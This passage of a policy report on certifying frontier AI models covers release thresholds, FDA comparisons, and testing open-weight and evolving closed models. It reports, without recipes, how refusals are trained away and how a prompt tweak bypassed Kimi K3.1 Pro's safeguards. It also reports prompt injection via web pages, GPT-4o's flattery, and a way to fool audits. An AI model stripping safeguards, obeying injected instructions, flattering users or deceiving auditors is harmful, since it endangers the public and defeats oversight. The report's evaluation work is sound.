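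A certifier could set the failing score before the exercise began, for example by ruling that a model fails if any team's report scores 5 or more for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 would then have passed, and everyone could have seen by how much. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a LessWrong post, points out that Anthropic already adds protections before a model crosses CB-2, and proposes formal intermediate warning levels. One such level could be a score of 3, which could require the developer to pay for a second exercise with different experts.

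The certifier would also have to give reasons, because a developer whose model fails needs to know what to fix, and other developers need to know what standard they will face. Some reasons would be dangerous to publish, such as the exact step in making a pathogen where Heron helped most. The certifier could publish the score and the limit, and send the rest to the developer in confidence.

Many decisions would approve a release with restrictions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two sets of rules. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organizations doing security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 and must pass vetting. By default, they must also let the company keep their data for 30 days so it can check for misuse, according to Anthropic's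 *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

A certificate could turn arrangements like these into conditions that the developer can't quietly drop. For Heron, it could also set out a sequence of stages:

| Stage | Who can use Heron | What the certifier wants to know before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 vetted security teams, through the API, for 60 days | Does it cheat or break things in real work? |
| 2 | Any customer, through the API, with filters | How often do attackers get through, and how quickly do staff catch them? |
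| 3 | Anyone, as a download | No later stage, so every question needs an answer before the file goes up |

Two months without an incident among the 50 security teams in stage 1 would be good evidence about accidents, but almost none about what a terrorist could do with Heron, because the certifier has chosen teams that are unlikely to attempt misuse. The certifier would still need skilled attackers to test the filters before stage 2.

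A developer that disagreed with a refusal could appeal to a panel of people who took no part in the original decision, and Heron's release status would not change during the appeal. Because nobody has a commercial reason to challenge an approval, the appeals would come from developers contesting refusals, and the panel would mostly hear arguments for leniency. Letting an examiner appeal against an approval would partly correct this imbalance.

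The certifier would need a deadline too, and a rule for what happens if it misses the deadline. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published in June 2026, includes a compulsory examination by CAISI before release. According to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the developer can release the model anyway if CAISI doesn't finish in time, so the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. With a budget for about seven examinations a year, CAISI would miss many deadlines. But if models had to wait until the certifier finished, an underfunded office could block the whole industry. A compromise would be to let a developer go ahead with stage 1, but no further, when the deadline passes.

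### Four stopped, one missed

Any test that stops dangerous models will also stop some safe ones. Suppose 100 models come up for certification and 5 are dangerous. If the certifier's test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, then on average it will stop 4 dangerous models, miss 1 and hold up 9.5 of the 95 safe ones.

About 70% of the models that this test stops are therefore safe, so a developer who complains about a refusal will usually be right. The certificate is still worth having because only one of the 86 or 87 models that pass is dangerous, which lowers the risk from 5% to about 1.2%.

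The certifier can make the test stricter or more lenient. Let *M* be the loss from releasing a dangerous model and *D* the loss from delaying a safe one. The table compares five policies for the same 100 models, using invented error rates.

| Policy | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Dangerous models missed | Safe models held up | Cheapest when M is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0% | 0% | 5 | 0 | Below 0.6 D |
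| Lenient | 60% | 2% | 2 | 1.9 | 0.6 to 7.6 D |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 1 | 9.5 | 7.6 to 25 D |
| Strict | 95% | 30% | 0.25 | 28.5 | 25 to 266 D |
| Refuse everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 95 | Above 266 D |

The last column comes from comparing neighbouring rows. Moving from the lenient test to the middle one avoids one missed model and delays 7.6 more safe ones, so it is worthwhile if *M* is more than 7.6 times *D*. Moving from the middle test to the strict one avoids another 0.75 missed models and delays 19 more safe ones, so it is worthwhile if *M* is more than about 25 times *D* (19 divided by 0.75).

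The same costs give a rule for a single model. If *p* is the chance that Heron is dangerous, the certifier should hold it back when the expected cost of releasing it is greater than the expected cost of delay:

p × M > (1 − p) × D

which is the same as

p > D / (D + M)

Suppose a needless delay to Heron would cost its developer and customers $200 million. If the API version were dangerous, it might do $2 billion of damage before the developer shut it down. *M* is then 10 times *D*, the middle test is the best of the five policies, and the certifier should refuse this version if the chance of danger is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. A dangerous download might do $20 billion of damage, because nobody can recall the copies. *M* is then 100 times *D*, so the certifier should use the strict test and refuse the download if the chance of danger is above 1%. If the examiners put the chance of danger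 at 4% for both versions, the certifier should approve the API and refuse the download.

These figures are guesses, and *M* is much harder to guess than the other. For a pandemic, *M* could be so large that applying the formula would mean refusing nearly every release. When people disagree about whether to certify a model, they are often disagreeing about *M*, and writing the number down at least lets them see that.

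A second test can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose the certifier sends the 13 or 14 models that the middle test flags to a slower test, which clears 80% of the safe ones and catches 95% of the dangerous ones. Only about 2 safe models then face a long delay, the same as under the lenient test, but the certifier misses 1.2 dangerous models instead of 2. This works only if the slower test brings new information, because asking the same questions again would repeat the same mistakes.

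A certifier can make two errors: approving a dangerous model or holding up a safe one. If it approves a model that helps someone carry out an attack, the mistake will become public. If it holds up a safe model, nobody can prove that the model was safe, and the people who would have benefited may never know. Officials therefore have a reason to be too strict, while developers have a reason to be too lenient.

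Developers face the same trade-off when they set their filters. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively at first and warned that they would sometimes block harmless requests, though they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring virology and toxicology work that someone could use to cause harm. A developer can search its logs for harmless questions that the filters blocked, but a certifier has no such record when it refuses an entire model.

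### The comparison with drugs

Kevin Hassett had the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mind when he spoke of releasing models only once they were "proven safe". The FDA has to approve every new medicine before a company can sell it. The company first tries the drug on a few dozen people, mainly to check that it is safe and find a dose. It then runs trials with up to several hundred patients, followed by larger ones with as many as 3,000. The FDA aims to decide on most standard applications within ten months of accepting them for review, and on urgent ones within six. Companies pay fees of more than $4 million for a typical application. Before Congress introduced such fees in 1992, a review commonly took about two years.

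A ten-month, FDA-style review would be far too long for a frontier model. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had released three successors by November, when a reviewer would still have been working on the first model. Staged drug trials are a more useful example, since each stage limits how many people a bad drug can hurt while doctors learn about it.

Drug law also shows the risk of letting a product reach the market because a regulator missed a deadline. Under a 1938 act, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected, much as a model could go ahead under OpenAI's blueprint. In September 1960 an application for the sedative thalidomide reached Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the agency. She found the safety evidence incomplete and kept asking for more for over a year, restarting the 60 days each time. Meanwhile doctors abroad discovered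 that thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Congress changed the law in 1962 so that no new drug could go on sale until the FDA had actively approved it.

Deadlines can also rush officials whose approval is required. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that FDA approvals clustered just before the deadline, and that drugs approved in those last weeks were more likely to leave the market later for safety reasons or to need a new warning of serious danger. FDA staff disputed the data. If the pattern is real, a certifier should be able to extend its deadline once, for a published reason, when a late test gives a worrying result.

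Thalidomide returned in 1998, when the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, but only registered doctors could prescribe it and only registered pharmacies could supply it. The release of Mythos 5.2 to vetted organizations works in a similar way. This kind of restriction requires someone to control the supply, which a developer can do through an API but not once the weights are public.

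Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They call it "approval regulation" when the government grants a licence based on experiments it requires. Part of the case for such a system also applies to AI. Customers can't judge the safety of Heron any better than patients can judge a pill, and a company that needs a licence has a reason to run experiments it would otherwise skip.

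Carpenter and Ezell think a simple copy of the FDA would fit frontier AI badly. A pill has a fixed composition, but an AI product is hard to define exactly when the model's behaviour depends on its tools and on changes made by other firms. Drug trials also measure known kinds of outcome, such as deaths and side effects, whereas nobody can list all the ways frontier AI might go wrong, let alone give each a probability. The harm can also spread to people who never used the product. A trial with 3,000 willing patients measures what happens to those patients, but the certifier would learn nothing from 3,000 satisfied users of Heron about the harm one malicious user could do to others.

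They don't rule out approval, but they expect regulators to learn from lighter rules and better tests before they can run such a system well. That is a reasonable argument for starting with a narrow certificate in areas such as hacking, where the tests are most developed. It is a weaker argument for waiting, because a regulator that never makes release decisions won't get much practice at them.

### Should approval be compulsory?

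*Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, published in May 2026 by Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues against any requirement of this kind. Castro rejects the comparison with drugs. He considers a model an information product, closer to software or publishing, and says American law punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of requiring permission in advance. His argument fits a chatbot that writes essays better than an agent that breaks into computers. He also warns of delay, noting that the safety review of a new aircraft takes five to nine years. A six-week examination would be a much smaller burden, but only if the certifier had enough staff to finish on time.

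Castro's objection about foreign competition is the hardest to answer. Other countries will keep building powerful models, and some developers will post the weights online. American companies would then bear the cost of approval while a determined attacker could download a foreign model. The best reply is that even a temporary delay can be useful. If a foreign model with the same hacking skill appears six months later, software companies will have had six months to find and fix flaws in their products, which was the purpose of giving Mythos Preview to defenders first. The reply is less convincing in biology, where six months is a short time to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

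Mike Sexton argues for compulsory vetting in *Check Before Launch*, published by the think tank Third Way in August 2026. He notes that the government already intervenes in releases. In June it used an export-control order to suspend access to Fable 5 after another company reported a way around the model's safeguards, then lifted the restrictions without ever explaining what had changed. Sexton wants Congress to replace such improvised decisions with a predictable procedure in which experts, not political appointees, judge the evidence. Trusted defenders would get access first, and any decision to block or release a model would expire after a set time and be as reversible as possible.

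Castro suggests that Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Department of War would have looked very different if officials could have held up all of the company's releases. Sexton concedes that an administration could misuse such a power for reasons unrelated to safety. Licensed private auditors might be harder to pressure, but he warns that they could become rubber stamps for the companies that pay them. He also notes that neither bill in Congress that would create such auditors requires anyone to decide, before release, whether a model should be blocked.

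On politics, Sexton's argument is stronger. The order against Fable 5 was issued when no approval law existed, so the lack of one doesn't protect companies from arbitrary decisions. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would give a company something to cite in court. They wouldn't stop an administration determined to punish a company, and a compulsory certificate would give it another way to do so, which is a good reason to make the certifier independent of the White House.

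OpenAI called for a compulsory examination in its June blueprint, and in September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to pass binding rules before it adjourned. The company wanted common testing protocols, monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment", according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). An alignment evaluation checks whether a model does what its developer and users intend, so such a gate could catch a model that cheats or sabotages its work, but it would do less to stop a criminal from misusing a model that follows instructions.

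The best argument for OpenAI's position is that a company that is careful alone falls behind those that aren't, whereas a law would bind them all. Anthropic made this argument when it weakened its own promises. Stanciuc answers that a company that asks for regulation usually wants a particular kind. OpenAI can easily afford an examination that a startup can't, and Khan compares the audits and evaluations in the June blueprint to a tollbooth for startups trying to join the frontier. Charging each developer in proportion to its revenue would solve much of this problem. Congress would still have to decide whether the examiner can block a model's release, because the June blueprint didn't give it that power.

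## Certifying open-weight models

Once Heron's weights are online, its developer can't recall the copies, see what people do with them, or stop anyone from training the model to stop refusing requests. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish used one GPU and less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to about 1%. A certifier who approves the release is therefore also approving any version a capable user could make from it, and needs to test the worst of those versions.

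### Building the worst version

Examiners must first decide what kind of attacker to imitate. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a paper on why defences against harmful retraining erode as the training continues, assumes an attacker who has the weights and controls everything about the further training, including the data and the number of steps. This attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still good at other things, so a defence can succeed by preventing either one. If the examiners remove Heron's refusals but the model then produces gibberish, the defence may have worked, or the examiners may have done the retraining badly.

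The test itself has four steps. Examiners train away the refusals, train the model further on the dangerous subject, give it tools, and compare its scores with those of models that people can already get. Here are some invented scores for Heron on a biology test, where the certifier's limit is 60:

| Version | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Heron as uploaded | 4 |
| Heron with its refusals trained away | 46 |
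| The same, after more training on biology | 55 |
| The same, with web search and laboratory software | 63 |
| Best existing open model, after the same treatment | 58 |

The uploaded file scores 4 because it refuses nearly every question. An examiner who tested only that file would pass Heron easily, though a skilled user could raise its score above the limit.

### What OpenAI did to gpt-oss

OpenAI went through these steps before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain the model but couldn't build one like it from scratch.

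OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals using reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with a little adjustment the model kept its general ability. For biology, OpenAI trained the model to use a web browser and gave it questions written by experts. OpenAI also used another of its models, o3, to insert mistakes into published laboratory protocols so that gpt-oss could practise finding them.

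On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained version beat the human expert baseline on those questions but did worse than experts at finding faults in protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's open R1 model with browsing. The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" danger level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help towards a known biological threat.

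Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss for hacking on 264 puzzles from security competitions and blocked websites that contained the solutions. The training made little difference. On professional-level puzzles the improvement was within the margin of error, and in simulated computer networks every model, including o3, scored 0% unless it got hints. Most failures came from general problems, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early, rather than from hacking itself. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably couldn't.

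OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether attackers could retrain the model to the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that attackers could not retrain it to that level. On the second question, OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

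The study used small training sets and basic tools, and the team didn't put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A better-equipped attacker might have got further. The team also compared its retrained model with rival open models that nobody had retrained, so the study probably overstated gpt-oss's lead.

To repeat the exercise, a certifier would need people who can run this kind of training as well as OpenAI can, and few of them work outside the big AI companies. The attacker's computing budget alone could add $1 million or more to the $2 million assumed earlier for an ordinary examination.

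### Kimi K3 and the simulated company

Open models have become much better at hacking since then. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had made the model available online on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

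The institutes had K3 attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the previous best open model at hacking, and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. A real company would be harder to break into, because the simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in. On a separate test using flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never took full control of a target in 41 tries, while the best models did so in about 20.

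K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. But the assessment doesn't mention any retraining, so its scores are a lower bound on what the downloaded model can do. Examiners trying to build the most dangerous version would have gone on to retrain it.

Refusal rates are a poor substitute for such a test. When Mistral, a French developer, tested several open models on malicious hacking requests from three public test sets, K3 refused 94% of the requests. But K3 attacked a simulated company when government testers told it to. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that K3's successor helped with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with as many as 99.4% after a simple change to the prompt.

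### Leaving things out of the training data

Keeping a model from learning dangerous material in the first place might be a more durable safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, filtering documents related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. They then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about such threats. The filtered models resisted better than models with other defences in every case except an attack that tampers with a model's internal signals. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles weakened some of the other defences but didn't restore the dangerous knowledge in the filtered models.

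The result is good, but the attack was cheap. By the formula used earlier for training compute, retraining a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which costs around $14 at the chip speed and price assumed for Heron. The same attack on Heron would cost about $800, still a tiny fraction of the budget OpenAI assumed. An attacker with a million dollars would probably run out of suitable text long before running out of money, but 300 million tokens is not a limit on what attackers can do.

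Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information that a person or a search tool gives it later, as O'Brien and colleagues found. This is one reason for examiners to test with tools switched on.

OpenAI tried a milder version with less success. It filtered out hazardous biology documents and cut several other biology datasets by about half, but gpt-oss still did as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't halved, and found no substantial effect, perhaps because a model can still learn a fact it sees half as often.

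AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training text and practice tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October, but kept general programming. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering. The filtered model failed twice as often, but it still outperformed its predecessor.

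Hacking is probably harder to filter out than virology, because so much of it is ordinary programming used to exploit other people's mistakes. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is also a further-trained K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Moonshot's unfiltered version reached 90.5% with the missing data, so a certifier should assume that a skilled user could do the same until someone tries and fails.

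### Two months or twenty-four

Suppose the API and open-weight versions of Heron both pass, but two months after release somebody discovers that the examiners missed a reliable way to get the model's help with a pathogen. The developer shuts down the API version the same day, so misusers had access to it for two months. Nobody can shut down the downloaded copies. If those stay useful to misusers for 24 months, until better models or defences make Heron irrelevant, the exposure is 12 times as long.

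The ratio depends on some simple assumptions. If Heron loses its usefulness to misusers steadily over the 24 months, instead of all at once at the end, the download's exposure is only about six times that of the API version. Better monitoring that cut the time to find the flaw from two months to one would halve the API version's exposure without changing the download's, so the ratio would rise from 12 to 24.

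Discovering the flaw is still useful when the model's weights can be downloaded, because hospitals, software companies and DNA suppliers can prepare. But misusers could also learn about the flaw and would have 22 months left to exploit it.

### The case for publishing weights

Open weights make some parts of certification easier. Anybody with enough computing power can retrain Heron, study its internals and publish the results without asking the developer or signing a confidentiality agreement. If the official examiners of an open model do a poor job, a university group can repeat the examination and publicly expose its flaws.

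Anyone can also check that they have the right file by calculating its hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 formula turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single weight gives a completely different result. Developers usually split a large model into many files, so Heron's certificate would list a hash for each. A bank could download Heron, run the formula and compare the results with the certificate to confirm that it had exactly what the examiners tested, while an API customer has to trust the developer on this.

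Developers of open models argue that these models help defenders. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, says in *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in* (Ortiz, 2026) that companies can build security tools on an open model without fearing that it will be discontinued. The June order that suspended Claude Fable 5 gave companies reason to worry about closed models. Moonshot argues that open models let more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested Mistral's latest model on source code and found that it matched other leading security models at detecting flaws. The firm also liked being able to adapt the model and run it for clients with strict rules about where their data can go.

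This argument is strongest for hacking, because the owner of a program can use the model to find a flaw and then fix it. But the old systems Moonshot mentions are often the slowest to get fixes, and an attacker needs only one unfixed system. In biology, defenders benefit more slowly because vaccines take so long to develop.

### If an equal model is already out

Developers of open models also argue that the added risk is small if an equally capable model is already available. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier releases, because it could do little about the model after release. The argument is sound within limits. If a model that is already downloadable scores 58 on the biology test and Heron's worst version also scores 58, refusing to certify Heron does not reduce the capability available to an attacker.

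Wallace and colleagues warn that successive open releases could push capability to a high or critical level even if no single release is a clear jump. Something like this may already be happening in hacking. GLM-5.2, the best open model in June 2026, reached step 11 of the simulated attack. K3 reached step 17 in July, and K3.1 Pro beat K3 on Moonshot's own test in October. Each developer could argue that its release added little to what the previous open model could already do.

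A fixed limit prevents this. With a limit of 60, the version of Heron that scored 63 fails, even though it is only 5 points ahead of its best rival. If a rival scoring 65 were already on the internet, refusing Heron might do little good. The certifier should still refuse, because a release certificate is a statement that a model met a safety limit, and somebody else's earlier mistake doesn't help Heron meet it.

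The argument that a release adds little risk because an equally capable model already exists also fails if that model is closed. Moonshot aims not to publish weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, this rule would allow the company to publish a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic gives only to vetted organizations. Criminals could use Moonshot's model freely but not Mythos, even though the two might get the same test scores.

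Two open models with equal scores may still differ in how easy they are to use. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), while Ergo, which Amazon released in December, has 598 billion. If each weight takes up half a byte, Ergo would fit in the memory of four 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 chips, while K3 would need 18. A small criminal group could run Ergo much more easily. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they judged added risk by test scores alone, without considering such differences.

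### The paperwork for Kimi, Mistral and Ergo

Developers often make an open model available online before they publish the weights, and a certifier could use the gap to finish its work.

| Model | First available | Weights due | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July | 11 days |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October 2026 | 27 October | 21 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October 2026 | 4 November | 11 days |
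| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 1 December | None |

A six-week examination wouldn't fit into any of these gaps, so either the certifier would need the weights before the public launch or the developer would have to wait.

Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's scores with and without the filtering, and its release rule. Maier calls this account frank and unusual for a model launch, though he notes that it appeared in a launch post rather than a technical report. The test is Moonshot's own, so a certifier would have to rerun it or use another.

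Mistral planned to test Large 4 for about three weeks with developers, security leaders and government authorities before releasing the weights, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). When it released them, it reported that the model refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate it had measured among open models. This rate applies to the model as released, before anyone retrains it.

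Mistral also kept training the model during those three weeks. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 28% to 41%, and Mistral reported large gains in defensive security as well. The testers who started on 6 October therefore tested a noticeably weaker model than the one released. A certificate for the preview would have listed the wrong hashes, and the certifier would have had to test the final file again. Developers of open models therefore have to stop training before the last examination begins.

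Amazon's launch post for Ergo (2026) emphasizes coding scores, speed and cost, and the company has posted the files on Hugging Face with a model card and its own licence. Amazon already has rules for judging severe risks in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) used them to evaluate a closed Amazon model, Nova 2.0 Lite, in three areas: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; hacking; and automated AI research. A certifier would want the same kind of report for Ergo, plus results from retraining the model. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is sixteen months older than Ergo but still a better template than any refusal rate or coding score.

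### Who would apply?

A certification scheme needs an applicant. Mistral is in Paris and Moonshot in Beijing, and neither has to ask an American certifier before putting a file on the internet. (The voluntary American scheme leaves out open-weight models anyway.)

Under U.S. product law, the importer of a foreign-made toy has to certify that it meets the safety rules. For a model, the closest equivalent to an importer is a company that hosts the file or rents out computers to run it, such as Hugging Face or a cloud service. Regulators can locate such a company, and it has a reputation to protect. It could submit the file and pay the fee, but it couldn't answer questions about how the developer trained the model, so the certificate would have to state a lower level of assurance.

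Countries could also accept each other's certificates, as some do for radio equipment. A French body might examine Large 4 once for several markets. Such an agreement is harder to imagine between the United States and China.

Making hosts responsible would mostly protect ordinary customers, who get their models from well-known services, but a determined attacker could download the weights from a site in another country. A certifier could still help by examining important foreign models that nobody submits and publishing warnings about them, preferably before the weights are released.

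Modified copies of open-weight models are harder to certify. In 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Perplexity could have applied for a certificate for its version even if DeepSeek had never applied for one for the original. But many people who post altered models are hobbyists who use made-up names and will not pay $2 million for an examination.

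Many copies of a certified model need no examination. People often compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware, which changes the hash but adds no skills. If the uploader states the exact program and settings, the host can repeat the compression on the certified file and check whether the hashes match. The host could also accept a copy with a small amount of extra training, labelled as an altered version that the certificate doesn't cover. Expensive or specialized retraining would still require a new application.

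All this relies on uploaders honestly reporting where their model came from. Developers can hide a watermark in the weights to help trace copies, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards against biological misuse, reports that further training or deleting some of the weights can weaken or remove the watermark. A host that receives an anonymous model may have no way to tell that it started out as Heron. The host would have to treat the file as a new model and run at least a short test of dangerous abilities before offering it.

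## Certifying closed models that keep changing

In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that its model, GPT-4o, had begun to flatter them and agree with almost anything. OpenAI blamed a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that researchers who had tested GPT-4o days earlier couldn't know whether their results still applied. A safety certificate based on those results would have had the same problem.

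### More than the weights

When a customer sends Heron a request through the API, the developer's software adds hidden instructions (a system prompt) that tell the model how to behave. A filter checks the request and may block it. Heron then reasons, perhaps using tools such as web search, and a second filter may check the answer. Monitoring software flags suspicious conversations for staff, and account rules limit who can use the service and how much.

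Even account rules such as rate limits affect safety. In May 2026 Anthropic allowed its lowest tier of API customers 50 requests a minute and a higher tier 4,000, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use. At those rates, one attacker would need about two weeks to make a million attempts from the lowest tier and just over four hours from the higher one.

A certificate for the weights alone would miss all of this. Heron's would have to list at least the following:

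| Part of the service | What the certificate records |
|---|---|
| Weights | A fingerprint of the file, and any compression the developer applies when running it |
| Hidden instructions | A fingerprint of the system prompt |
| Filters and monitoring | Versions, settings, and how quickly staff must respond |
| Tools | Each tool, and which systems it can reach |
| Running settings | The longest reasoning time |
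| Account rules | Who may use Heron, what checks they pass, and their request limits |
| Places | The regions and cloud services that offer this version |

Listing exact versions won't work for every component. A good developer may update its filter every day to block new attacks, and the certificate shouldn't prevent that. The certificate could instead require the filter to stop a minimum share of attacks, such as 99.9% of a secret set that the certifier reruns after each update.

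Developers also run different versions at the same time, such as when they test a new filter on 5% of customers. The certificate has to cover each version or forbid it. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, would need separate certificates even though they share an underlying model.

### Which changes need a retest?

The certifier can't examine every change, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones to examine. One option is to sort changes by which claims in the safety case they affect.

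| What the change affects | Examples | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | More servers of the same type; an extra filter on top of the existing ones | Give notice |
| The evidence for one claim | A looser filter; a higher request limit | Pass a partial retest before the change goes live |
| Several claims, or a danger the safety case doesn't cover | Further training; a tool that lets Heron act on other systems | Get a new certificate |

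The certificate should include this list, and any unlisted change should be presumed to need a partial retest until the certifier decides otherwise. But the developer should be free to tighten a safeguard immediately and report it afterwards, since waiting for permission would leave a known weakness unfixed.

Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger recertification, whereas financial auditors have thresholds for what counts as material. Small changes can also add up. Examiners could rerun a fixed set of tests every three months and compare the results with those from the original examination, because comparing them only with the previous quarter's might miss a slow decline.

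### Same weights, 27 times the risk

Suppose that three months after Heron is certified, its developer lets it control a computer by viewing the screen, moving the mouse and typing. In the same update, the developer loosens the filter because customers have complained that it blocks harmless chemistry homework. The weights and their fingerprint haven't changed.

The looser filter affects one claim in the safety case, that the filters stop nearly every attempt. Examiners attack the new filter 1,000 times and succeed four times. The 95% upper bound on the success rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.9%, so up to 9,000 attempts in a million could get through instead of 1,000. On its own, this change would need only a partial retest, which five specialists could do in a week for about $30,000 in pay.

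Computer control affects the other two claims. The staff who look for misuse are used to reading text and would now have to interpret clicks and screenshots. The assumption that a novice gains little from an hour of access was made for a model that could only give advice, but Heron could now spend that hour running design software or ordering materials. Computer control also creates a new danger, because a web page can contain hidden instructions that Heron might follow even when its user is honest. Heron therefore needs a new certificate.

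If a developer gives a model control of a computer and also replaces its filter, examiners should test the two changes together because their effects can multiply. If nine times as many requests get past the new filter, and computer control makes each of them three times as likely to lead to serious harm, the risk is 27 times what the certifier approved. Separate tests would have found only a ninefold and a threefold increase. The certifier might allow computer control with the old filter, and only for vetted customers.

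### Proving which weights produced an answer

Customers also need to know that the service they reach is the one that was certified, and developers' own labels don't reliably show this. OpenAI attaches a "system fingerprint" to some API responses, a code meant to identify the setup that handled the request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes for six model names between March and May 2026, keeping the prompt and settings for each name fixed. GPT-4.1 returned 223 different codes, and a dated version of GPT-4o, the sort that researchers treat as fixed, returned 37. Many of the changes may be trivial, but customers can't tell which because OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the codes mean.

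A stronger method starts with a cryptographic commitment, a short code that the developer computes from the weights and publishes. The certifier confirms that the code matches the weights it examined, so the developer can't later pass off another file as the certified one. But customers of a closed model don't have the weights, and they can't tell from the code alone which weights produced their answers.

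Cryptographic proofs can show that. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented one system, FlashProve, in November, and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, described another the same month. In outline, Sable works like this:

1. The developer converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary AI calculations can round differently on different machines and a proof needs one exact result.
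2. The developer commits to the converted weights.
3. For each answer it has to prove, the developer's computer also commits to the intermediate steps of the calculation.
4. A program turns the steps into equations and checks them at random points that the developer can't choose. A false step would almost certainly break an equation.
5. Anyone can check the finished proof in about a minute, without having the weights.

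Making a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens to a model with 32 billion weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times. Spot checks would make proofs affordable, since proving one answer in 10,000 at 95 times the normal cost would add about 1% to Heron's computing bill.

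The certifier would have to choose which answers to check from those customers had already received. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a weakness in an earlier scheme that could let a provider serve customers from a cheap model and use the advertised one only to pass the checks.

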